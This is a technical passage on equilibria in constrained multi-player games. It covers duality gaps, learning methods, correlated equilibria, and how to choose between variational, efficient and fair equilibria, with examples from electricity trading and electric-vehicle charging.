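If the constraint is shared and the game has a potential, an equilibrium exists as long as at least one joint policy is feasible. Alatur and colleagues show this by the same argument as in static games: the feasible policy that maximises the potential is an equilibrium. For shared constraints without a potential, Ni and colleagues describe the existence of Nash equilibria under weaker conditions as an open problem. Beyond finite games, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) cites results by Dufour and others, including some for games in which each player's action adds a separate term to the rewards and to the transition probabilities.

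### Why prices can fail

A natural way to learn an equilibrium is to impose a penalty λ per unit of cost and let the players learn in the resulting unconstrained game. The penalty rises when the expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. This is sound for a single decision-maker because the best reward under the constraint equals the value of the dual problem, in which the penalty replaces the constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this property, called strong duality, even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

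Alatur and colleagues use the matrix game to show that strong duality can fail with several players. At price λ, both players get 3 if they both choose action 1 and 4 − λ if they both choose action 2. No independent randomisation beats the better of these two, because the expected value is linear in each player's own probability. The dual value is the minimum over λ of

max(3, 4 − λ) + λ/2,

which is 3.5, at λ = 1. The best feasible reward is only 3.09.

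At λ = 1, the two best joint choices are (0, 0), which is feasible but gives only 3, and (1, 1), which incurs twice the permitted cost. If the players always find the best joint choice at the current λ, then λ ends up hovering around 1 and the players alternate between these two choices. A method that returns the policy from a random round would then return an infeasible one about half the time.

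The middle of the curve, p = q = √½, is an equilibrium of the unconstrained game when the multiplier is λ = 3 − √2 ≈ 1.59. But this equilibrium is unstable, so the multiplier would not keep the players there. If player 2 raises q slightly, player 1's best response is p = 1, and if player 2 lowers it, the best response is p = 0.

The gap of 0.41 is the value of coordination. If a coin toss told both players which action to choose, they would earn 3.5 on average at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. A single agent who controlled both actions could achieve the same result, but players who randomise independently cannot.

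Feng and colleagues claim that the strong Slater condition restores strong duality. The matrix game satisfies this condition, since either player can bring the cost to zero, but the duality gap remains. Their proof assumes that the outcome distributions of independent policies form a convex set, but the coin toss is a mixture of two such distributions that independent policies cannot produce. Their bound on the constraint violation also fails in this game. It implies that the violation vanishes whichever equilibrium the players find at each price, but when the players alternate as described, the expected violation stays near 1/4. The error is in the last step of the bound's proof, which compares with a different price in each round although the preceding lemma allows only one fixed price.

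Alternation need not be a defect if the limit applies to a long-run average and policies may change over time. Players can then coordinate by round number instead of by coin. If both choose action 1 in odd rounds and action 2 in even rounds, they satisfy the limit on average, earn 3.5 and have no reason to deviate. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* uses a similar idea. It changes the prices after solving each game and shows that the sequence of solutions is a time-varying Nash solution.

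### Learning without prices

Alatur and colleagues avoid the duality gap by changing only one player's policy at a time. Their coordinate-ascent method starts from a feasible joint policy and repeats three steps.

1. With the others' policies fixed, each player computes a feasible policy within ε/2 of their best response. This is a problem for a single decision-maker, so pricing works.
2. The player with the largest gain switches, provided the gain exceeds ε/2.
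3. If no gain is that large, the method stops.

Every switch raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n players, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most nH, so the method makes at most 2nH/ε switches. When it stops, no player can gain more than ε.

In the matrix game, the starting point determines which equilibrium the players reach. They go from (0.2, 0.2) to (0, 0), from (0.4, 0.4) to one end of the curve, and from (0, 0.7) to about (0.71, 0.70), close to the best point.

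With a single constraint, a feasible starting point is easy to find if the game is small enough to list all joint actions. Dynamic programming gives a joint policy with the lowest expected cost, and because this policy is deterministic, it splits into a separate policy for each player. With several constraints, finding a feasible starting point can be hard.

If the players must learn the transition probabilities from samples, the number of samples grows as 1/ε³ when they can query any state and action directly, and as 1/ε⁵ when they must explore by playing and stay feasible throughout. Both bounds also grow as the margin in the strong Slater condition shrinks.

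In one test, two robots crossed a four-by-four grid from the same corner, with a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost of collisions. Coordinate ascent found a policy under which the robots collide once with probability 0.1, whereas under one solution of the dual problem they collide every time.

Taking turns requires coordination. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let all players update at once, each seeing only the state, their own actions and rewards, and the shared cost. From the current policy π′, the players approximately minimise

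Φ(π) + L|π − π′|² subject to V_c(π) + L|π − π′|² ≤ α − β,

where Φ is the potential in terms of costs, β is a small safety margin and L bounds how fast the gradients change. The quadratic terms make both functions strongly convex. Within each round, every player takes gradient steps on their own cost while the estimated constraint cost is acceptable, and on the constraint cost otherwise. Because Φ has the same gradient in player i's policy as J_i, these separate steps together form a joint step on Φ.

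The convergence theorem requires a strictly feasible start and a uniform Slater condition. There must be a fixed ζ > 0 such that every strictly feasible π′ has some π with

V_c(π) + L|π − π′|² ≤ α − ζ.

This condition lets the players move together, unlike the strong Slater condition, but it requires that a short move gain a minimum margin even from a point very close to the limit. It holds in the matrix game with pq ≤ 1/2, with ζ of about 0.02, but fails for the two touching squares because the expected cost is almost flat near the corner.

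With exact gradients, the method needs order ε⁻⁴ steps, from ε⁻² rounds of ε⁻² steps each. With gradients estimated from play, the bound is about ε⁻⁷ samples, compared with ε⁻⁵ for unconstrained games. For static potential games, the log-barrier method of Jordan and Kamgarpour improves the exact-gradient bound to ε⁻³, but it does not cover games with changing states. Jordan, Barakat and He also note that all players must run the same algorithm, which is itself a form of coordination.

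### Correlated play

The coin toss in the matrix game is an example of correlated play. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution z and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing some recommendations with other actions. In games without constraints, these conditions are linear inequalities in z. The correlated equilibria therefore form a convex set, and a linear program finds the best one.

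*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies the constrained version, in which z must be feasible and players may use only deviations that keep their own constraints satisfied. The allowed deviations now depend on z, and the set of equilibria need not be convex.

In one example from the literature, players 1 and 2 each choose action A or B. Player 1 is indifferent between all outcomes, and player 2 earns 1 at (A, B) and 0 otherwise. The shared cost is 1 at (A, B), −1/2 at (A, A) and −1 whenever player 1 chooses B. The expected cost may not exceed zero.

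| Distribution | Expected cost | Player 2's reward | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) with probability 2/3, (A, B) with 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | yes |
| (B, A) always | −1 | 0 | yes |
| equal mixture of these two | −1/2 | 1/6 | no |

In the mixture, player 2 can always choose B, which raises their reward to 1/2 and brings the expected cost to exactly zero. The slack when player 1 chooses B offsets the extra cost when player 1 chooses A. Without constraints, there is no slack to transfer, so a mixture of two equilibria is always an equilibrium.

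The same game shows why deviations must include randomised ones. At (A, A), player 2 cannot feasibly make a definite switch to B, but switching with probability 1/3 is feasible and profitable. If only definite switches counted as deviations, (A, A) would be an equilibrium. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* proves that an equilibrium exists whenever the feasible distributions form a non-empty, compact, convex set, but it considers only definite switches. Ni and colleagues allow randomised deviations and claim existence for shared constraints under a condition weaker than strong Slater. Their proof has a gap, because it finds a fixed point of the union of the players' improvement maps, which guarantees only that at least one player cannot gain.

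Non-convexity also makes the best equilibrium hard to find. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find an approximate equilibrium whose value, measured by a linear function such as total reward, is within any fixed factor of the best. The problem becomes tractable if the number of constraints or the number of actions is fixed, in which case their algorithm searches a grid of Lagrange multipliers for the players' deviation problems. It is also tractable if a player's allowed deviations do not depend on the other players, as with a bidder's own budget in an auction.

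Chen, Ma and Zhou's 2022 learning method for constrained Markov games guarantees the equilibrium conditions only on average over its random output. Averages of equilibria need not be equilibria, so the result may not be an equilibrium.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the easier task of finding any constrained correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general. Ni and colleagues leave open whether the problem is easier when all players share the same constraints.

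## By what standard should one equilibrium be preferred to another?

The standard depends on whether the aim is to predict what self-interested players will do or to choose an outcome on their behalf. A good prediction matches the way the players interact, but choosing for them requires a view of how they should share the burden of the constraint. Most such views require some comparison of the players' costs. The variational equilibrium has become the default for both purposes, but for different reasons.

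### Predicting what players will do

No player can gain by deviating alone from any GNE, so self-interest alone does not favour one GNE over another. Predicting which one the players reach requires knowing the rules of their interaction. In the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1, players who respond in turn from (0, 0) end at (1, 0) if player 1 moves first and at (1/2, 1/2) if player 2 does. Players who pay a common price per unit end at (3/4, 1/4).

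*Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis* (Le Cadre, Jacquot and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to households that generate power and trade it with their neighbours. Each trade has a shared constraint, because a household cannot buy more from its neighbour than the neighbour sells to it. The buyer and seller each have their own multiplier for this constraint, which is the price they put on the trade. If a market sets a single price for every trade, the two multipliers are equal and the outcome is a variational equilibrium. Without such a market the multipliers can differ, and the paper treats every GNE as a possible outcome.

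Players may also ignore the constraint. *New insights on generalized Nash games with shared constraints* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2009) argues that a GNE may be the wrong concept when someone outside the game imposes the limit. It proposes the constrained Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of the game without the shared constraint that also satisfies the constraint. The two-player game above has no constrained Nash equilibrium, because without the limit the players choose (1, 1/2), and their total of 3/2 exceeds the limit. If the limit were 3/2 or more, (1, 1/2) would be a constrained Nash equilibrium.

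If the costs are convex, a constrained Nash equilibrium is also a variational equilibrium, with all multipliers on the shared constraint equal to zero. Changing the units of any player's cost does not affect it. The concept suits a regulator who wants to know whether a limit will hold without enforcement. When the resource is scarce, no such equilibrium exists, so the concept cannot be used to decide how to share it.

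### The case for a single price

One argument for the variational equilibrium, in which every player faces the same shadow price, is Kulkarni's point that an administrator cannot charge anonymous players different prices. There are also fast algorithms for computing it, and where it is unique, a designer can predict the outcome whatever the starting point.

*The Limits of "Fairness" of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons engineers have given for using the variational equilibrium. Papers on autonomous driving, traffic routing and supply chains cite fairness. Those on electric vehicle charging cite existence and uniqueness, and those on wireless communication and environmental games give no reason.

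The strongest argument is a theorem about total cost. Suppose that the costs are decoupled, meaning that each J_i depends only on x_i, and that they are convex. Let T(x) = Σ_i J_i(x_i). The gradient of T in player i's variables is ∇_i J_i, so the whole gradient of T is the pseudo-gradient F. If x is a variational equilibrium and y is any point of C, then by convexity

T(y) ≥ T(x) + F(x)·(y − x) ≥ T(x),

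so x has the lowest total cost in C. Conversely, if x minimises T over the convex set C, no move from x towards another point y of C can lower T to first order, so F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 and x is a variational equilibrium. With decoupled costs, then, the variational equilibria are exactly the feasible points of least total cost. In the two-player game the total is 1/8 at (3/4, 1/4) and 1/4 at either end of the segment of equilibria.

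Kulkarni connects this result to competitive markets. If a seller of the capacity and its buyers all take the price λ as given, they trade exactly the shares of the variational equilibrium. If players measure their costs in money and can compensate one another, no further trade could make them all better off.

If nobody pays compensation, a low total cost can still leave one player with nothing. Suppose two players share one unit of a good, and a share x is worth x to player 1 and 0.99x to player 2. The variational equilibrium gives the whole unit to player 1, because both players face the same price and player 2 does not want to buy at that price.

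### When players affect each other's costs

The theorem fails in general when the costs are coupled. Kulkarni shows that F is still the gradient of the total cost exactly when no player's choice affects the sum of the other players' costs. A choice may still raise one opponent's cost and lower another's, as long as the two effects cancel.

Kulkarni also gives an example of how inefficient the variational equilibrium can otherwise be, and the following story has the same structure. An orchard and a beekeeper share one unit of water. A unit used by the orchard is worth 0.01 to the orchard and 1 to the beekeeper, whose bees feed on the blossom. A unit used by the beekeeper is worth 0.02 to the beekeeper and nothing to the orchard. Both always want more water, so every split of the unit is a GNE. The variational equilibrium gives all the water to the beekeeper, because 0.02 is more than 0.01,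 and the total benefit is 0.02, compared with 1.01 if the orchard had all the water.

The orchard and the beekeeper would both be better off at that second equilibrium, so the variational equilibrium is the worse choice by any reasonable standard. We can conclude this without comparing one player's benefit with the other's.

The same can happen in less contrived games. In Harker's example, the total cost is −106 at the variational equilibrium (5, 9). Along the other equilibria, it falls from −123 at (9, 6) to about −140 at (10, 5). A planner who wanted the lowest total cost among the equilibria would choose (10, 5), but player 2 would object because its cost would be higher there, at −33.75 compared with −81 at (5, 9).

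Whether the variational equilibrium is efficient sometimes depends on how the planner counts delay. Suppose that all users of a communication link suffer the same delay. If the planner counts the delay once for each user, the variational equilibrium is generally inefficient. Kulkarni shows that it is efficient if the planner counts the link's delay only once, as some studies of network congestion do, provided that each user's benefit depends only on their own traffic.

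### How much can an equilibrium lose?

Kulkarni measures the efficiency of an equilibrium as its total benefit divided by the largest feasible total. The orchard example has an efficiency of about 2%, and smaller private values bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The worst-case efficiency over all the games Kulkarni considers is therefore zero, both for variational equilibria and for GNEs in general.

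With decoupled costs, variational equilibria are efficient, but other GNEs can be arbitrarily inefficient. If one unit of a resource is worth 1 to player 1 and 0.01 to player 2, every split is a GNE, including the one that gives everything to player 2.

Efficiency can be guaranteed to some degree if the players' values do not differ too much. Suppose all players always want more, and an extra unit for any player raises the total benefit by at least α and at most β. Every GNE then uses the whole capacity C, so its total benefit is at least the benefit at zero use plus αC, while no feasible total exceeds the benefit at zero use plus βC. If the benefit at zero use is not negative, every GNE has an efficiency of at least α/β. For example, if values lie between 2 and 5 per unit, no GNE loses more than 60% of the greatest feasible total benefit.

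Another remedy is a reserve price, where the administrator charges every player π per unit and players who value a unit at less than π drop out. Suppose three players value a unit at 1, 0.6 and 0.1. Without a charge, the worst GNE gives everything to the third player. With π = 0.5, only the first two remain, and the worst GNE has an efficiency of 0.6. With π = 0.7, only the first player remains and the outcome is efficient. If π exceeds 1, every player drops out and the efficiency is zero, so the administrator needs a reasonable estimate of the highest value.

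Prices that depend on the players' own behaviour can also lead to inefficient outcomes. In a mechanism that Kulkarni takes from earlier work by Johari, players submit payments and share the capacity in proportion to them. If they take the resulting price as given, they reach the variational equilibrium of the game with decoupled benefits. If they anticipate how their payments change the price, the efficiency can fall to 3/4, but no lower.

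For electricity trading, Le Cadre and colleagues prove that the variational equilibria are exactly the outcomes with the highest total benefit, because each household's benefit depends only on its own decisions. They then estimate how much total benefit could be lost at the other equilibria in a three-node network. Node 0 is the main grid, and nodes 1 and 2 are households joined by a line of capacity 5. Trading with the grid costs household 2 less than household 1, so the best outcome sends power from the grid through household 2 to household 1 and fills the line between them. The equilibria form two separate pieces, one for each direction in which power can fill the line.

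The worst equilibrium that Le Cadre and colleagues found fills the line in the opposite direction, giving a total benefit of 255.5 instead of 378.3. They describe the loss as more than 50%, but 255.5 is about 68% of 378.3, so the loss is about a third. They found this equilibrium by trying a grid of extra charges on the trades, so worse ones may exist.

The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as zero benefit. If every outcome were worth 100 more in total, the best total would be 1.35 times the worst instead of 1.48 times, although the difference of 122.8 would stay the same.

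Belgioioso, Ananduta and colleagues also design a market for energy trading that leads to a variational equilibrium, which they describe as economically efficient, strategically stable and operationally safe. Every GNE is stable and respects the network's limits, so only efficiency could distinguish the variational equilibrium from the others. The theorem on decoupled costs does not establish that efficiency, because each household's costs in their model depend on the other households' choices through totals.

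### Three levels of comparability

Even with decoupled costs, "least total cost" is meaningful only if the planner can add the players' costs together. Hall and colleagues examine this problem with a tool from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. They specify which comparisons a planner can make by listing the changes to the cost functions that should not affect the decision.

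| Level | Changes that should not matter | What the planner can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal non-comparability | J_i → a_i·J_i + b_i, with a_i > 0 | nothing between players |
| Cardinal unit comparability | J_i → a·J_i + b_i, with a > 0 | increases and decreases in cost |
| Cardinal full comparability | J_i → a·J_i + b, with a > 0 | increases, decreases and levels of cost |

At the first level, each player's cost has its own unit and its own zero, as when each person rates discomfort on a private scale. At the second, all costs have a common unit, so the planner can say that a transfer lowers player 1's cost by more than it raises player 2's. The planner can say which player is worse off only at the third level.

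The set of GNEs does not depend on comparisons between players' costs, because multiplying a player's cost by a_i or adding b_i does not change how that player ranks their own choices. In the KKT conditions, player i's multiplier λ_i becomes a_i·λ_i, and the conditions still hold because each player has their own multiplier. Any strictly increasing transformation of a player's cost also leaves the set unchanged if players do not randomise. If they do, their ranking of lotteries can change unless the transformation has the form a_i·J_i + b_i.

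The variational equilibrium requires the players' costs to be unit comparable. Multiplying every cost by the same factor a leaves the equilibrium unchanged and turns its common multiplier λ into aλ, but a common multiplier cannot adjust to a different factor for each player. An ordinary Nash game has no shared multiplier, so it requires no comparability. Unit comparability is therefore needed only when the planner decides how much of the shared resource each player gives up.

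The charging game of Hall and colleagues, with two identical cars and one unit of charge, illustrates both results. The costs

J_i = (1 − x_i)² + 0.2·x_i·(x1 + x2)

reproduce the numbers they report. When the whole unit is in use, the multipliers are λ_1 = 1.8 − 2.2·x1 and λ_2 = 1.8 − 2.2·x2. Both are non-negative from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182), and these points are the equilibria. The multipliers are equal at (0.5, 0.5).

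Tripling the first car's cost also triples its multiplier, which stays non-negative for the same values of x1, so the set of equilibria does not change. But the variational equilibrium now requires 3(1.8 − 2.2·x1) = 1.8 − 2.2·x2, which gives about (0.659, 0.341). The first car gets about a third more charge than before.

Whether the first car should get more charge depends on what the factor of 3 represents. If the car is an ambulance, the extra charge may be justified. Hall and colleagues suggest another reading, in which owners care about how far they can drive and their cars differ in fuel economy. The variational equilibrium then gives more charge to less efficient cars, which is harder to justify.

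In other variations, three cars arrive with different amounts of charge, which increases the emptiest car's share, and the cars have differently shaped cost functions. One cost function rises exponentially with the shortfall, for an owner who urgently has to drive a long way. Each change moves the variational equilibrium, and each time the designer has to decide whether it should.

The factor may also be false. If the first car declares a cost k times its true one and the second car is honest, the first car's share is (1.8k + 0.4)/(2.2(k + 1)). This share is 0.659 for k = 3 and 0.76 for k = 10, and it approaches 0.818 as k grows, so a planner who relies on declared costs rewards exaggeration. Hall and colleagues therefore say that a planner who calls the variational equilibrium fair should check that players cannot manipulate their reports, that the model can represent their real costs, and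 that there is enough information to put these costs on a common scale.

### Choosing by a stated measure of fairness

Hall and colleagues propose stating a measure of fairness f and choosing the GNE with the lowest value of f, which they call a fair GNE. This replaces the equilibrium that a common multiplier happens to select. The set of GNEs does not depend on units, so any dependence of the choice on units comes from f alone, where it is visible. No player has a reason to deviate from the chosen outcome because it is an equilibrium, but restricting the choice to equilibria can exclude points that would be better for every player, such as (4, 8) in Harker's example.

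They study three measures in detail. The utilitarian measure is the players' total cost. Maximin, which they associate with the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the cost of the player who is worst off. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' savings relative to their costs at a benchmark outcome x⁰, for instance one where nobody receives anything.

| Measure | f(x) | Comparability needed | Computation when costs are quadratic and constraints linear |
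|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Σ_i J_i(x) | unit | usually a piecewise linear rule that the designer can work out in advance |
| Maximin | max_i J_i(x) | full | usually a new problem with quadratic constraints for each case |
| Nash bargaining | −Π_i (J_i(x⁰) − J_i(x)) | none | usually a search for the global minimum of a non-convex polynomial for each case |

Of these measures, the product of the players' savings needs the least information about the players, but it is the hardest to compute. If player i's cost changes from J_i to a_i·J_i + b_i, with a_i > 0, their saving and the product are both multiplied by a_i, so the same point still maximises the product.

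For general convex costs and a single shared constraint, the planner can search for the best equilibrium by varying the weights of normalised equilibria, but this can miss it if a player's multiplier is zero there. With two players, the planner can avoid this problem by searching along the curve of equilibria.

The next table gives the first car's share of one unit of charge in three versions of the charging game. In the last version, the first car needs 1.2 units and the second 0.8, so J_1 contains (1.2 − x1)² and J_2 contains (0.8 − x2)². The benchmark for Nash bargaining is the outcome in which neither car charges.

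| Rule | Identical cars | First car's cost tripled | Different needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Total cost | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Maximin | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

All four rules select the same equilibrium when the cars are identical, so a symmetric test case cannot show which rule a designer has chosen. When the first car's cost triples, only Nash bargaining still selects that equilibrium, which is an advantage if the factor is arbitrary but a drawback if it is real. The total cost under Nash bargaining is then 1.40, while the lowest total at any equilibrium is 1.24.

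The variational equilibrium differs here from the allocation with the lowest total cost, although both assume that the cars' costs are in comparable units, because the cars affect each other through the price. Moving charge from one car to the other leaves total demand, and so the price, unchanged. But each car's marginal cost includes the price rise that would follow if it alone drew more. When the first car's cost is tripled, this price rise adds more to its marginal cost than to the second car's, so equalising the marginal costs gives the first car less charge than it would receive at the lowest total cost.

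In the game with different needs, Hall and colleagues also vary the capacity. As it increases, the variational equilibrium gives each car half of every additional unit. Maximin favours the first car more and more until the capacity reaches about 1.3. At that capacity, the maximin choice reaches the end of the set of equilibria, where the first car's multiplier is zero and the car would not take more charge at the current price. From then on, no positive weights produce the maximin choice exactly. Above a capacity of about 1.54, the limit no longer binds and all four rules give the same unique equilibrium.

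Hall and colleagues also list alpha fairness and Jain's index, but mistakenly say that these, like their other formulas, should be minimised. Jain's index, (Σ_i J_i)²/(N·Σ_i J_i²), is 1 when all costs are equal and smaller when they are not, so minimising it selects the most unequal equilibrium, which for identical cars is one of the two ends of the set. Their formula for alpha fairness, Σ_i J_i^(1−α)/(1 − α), suits benefits that a planner wants to maximise. Minimising it over costs with α = 2 also selects an end of the set. One formula that works for costs is Σ_i J_i^p, which equals the total cost when p = 1 and approaches maximin as p grows.

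Both measures also need more than full comparability, since adding the same constant to every cost can change which outcome ranks higher. They make sense only if zero cost has a definite meaning.

Nash bargaining also has a weakness, because its result depends on the benchmark, which is what each player gets without an agreement. In the two-player game with the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1, suppose first that this is nothing for both players. At (α, 1 − α) they save α(2 − α) and α(1 − α) relative to that benchmark, and the product is largest at α ≈ 0.61. If the benchmark is instead an existing arrangement that gives each player half a unit, player 2 already has everything it wants. Every other equilibrium raises its cost, so the existing arrangement is the only outcome that both players can accept. Nash bargaining avoids comparing the players' costs, but whoever sets the benchmark can decide the result.

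A designer might also build fairness into the constraints. Ekpo, Argawal and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking Fairness in Multiagent Healthcare Automation*, aim for a fair division of work among learning agents. They argue that the usual method of adjusting the agents' rewards afterwards does not make fairness self-enforcing.

A rule that all players must respect can enforce fairness, but it also limits the deviations that would otherwise rule out wasteful outcomes. If the two players with the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1 must also have equal shortfalls, 1 − x1 = 1/2 − x2, then neither can move alone, and every point (t, t − 1/2) with t ≤ 3/4 is an equilibrium. One of them is (1/2, 0), which leaves half the capacity unused. Choosing a fair point among the original equilibria avoids this problem.

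### Selecting among variational equilibria

Other researchers restrict attention to variational equilibria and study how to choose among them when there are several, as can happen in a monotone game that is not strongly monotone. Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico (2022) point out in *Optimal selection and tracking of generalized Nash equilibria in monotone games* that most algorithms then converge to an arbitrary variational equilibrium, which may be inefficient. They let the designer choose a selection function φ, such as the total travel time of a fleet of vehicles or the distance from an efficient operating point of an electricity market, and compute the variational equilibrium with the lowest φ.

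Their method uses an update rule whose fixed points are the variational equilibria. After each application of this rule, the players take a small step that lowers φ. These steps shrink over time so that the players reach an equilibrium, but slowly enough that they can move along the set of equilibria to the best one. Because the two kinds of step alternate, the players don't have to solve a complete game for every improvement in φ. *A Semi-Decentralized Tikhonov-based Algorithm for Optimal Generalized Nash Equilibrium Selection* (2023) addresses the same selection problem for a convex φ and linear shared constraints.

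For example, let two players with costs −x1 and −x2 share one unit, with x1, x2 ≥ 0. Every split is a variational equilibrium, and φ = x1² + x2² selects the equal one. But if the costs are instead (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)², there is only one variational equilibrium, so the method returns (3/4, 1/4) whatever φ is. It excludes the other equilibria on the segment x1 + x2 = 1, including those a planner with a different idea of fairness might prefer.

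Someone must also choose the selection function. *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tries to avoid relying on a trusted central authority to do this. It gives each player a second cost function and defines a second game whose feasible joint strategies are the variational equilibria of the first. The solution is a variational equilibrium of this second game.

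Selecting an equilibrium through a second game still requires comparing the players' costs, but now the comparison is between their second costs. In the earlier game with costs −x1 and −x2, the second costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² lead to the selection (3/4, 1/4). Doubling player 2's second cost changes the selection to (2/3, 1/3).

### Weights as priority or bargaining power

Rosen's weights r_i let a planner deliberately treat players differently, since a player with twice the weight faces half the shadow price. If the costs are decoupled and convex, the theorem on total cost applies to the costs r_i·J_i, so the normalised equilibria are the feasible points with the lowest weighted total Σ_i r_i·J_i. If a player has weight 2, the planner counts each unit of that player's cost double. A planner allocating electricity might give a hospital such a weight.

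The weights represent priorities only if the costs already have a common unit. Doubling a player's weight has the same effect as doubling their cost, so nobody can tell from the outcome whether that player has priority or their cost is just measured in a different unit.

Priorities can also go into the costs. Hall and colleagues mention charging models in which cars pay different congestion tariffs according to their priority. Le Cadre and colleagues interpret the weights more descriptively. In their market, a weight other than 1 reflects a gap between a household's price and the grid's price for the same trade, for example because there are too few traders. They treat this gap as a rough sign of lost efficiency.

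Nash bargaining can account for bargaining power without a common unit of cost. For decoupled costs, the first-order condition for maximising the product of savings makes each player's multiplier proportional to their saving. The solution is therefore a normalised equilibrium with weights r_i = 1/(player i's saving). The weights adjust automatically to a change of units because each player's saving changes by the same factor as their cost. In the two-player game, if the benchmark is that both get nothing, the savings at α ≈ 0.61 are about 0.85 and 0.24, so player 2's weight is about 3.6 times player 1's.

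A planner can give player i bargaining power p_i by raising that player's saving to the power p_i before multiplying the savings together. The weights then become p_i/(player i's saving). If player 2 has twice the bargaining power of player 1, the equilibrium moves from α ≈ 0.61 to α ≈ 0.57, whatever units the players use for their costs.
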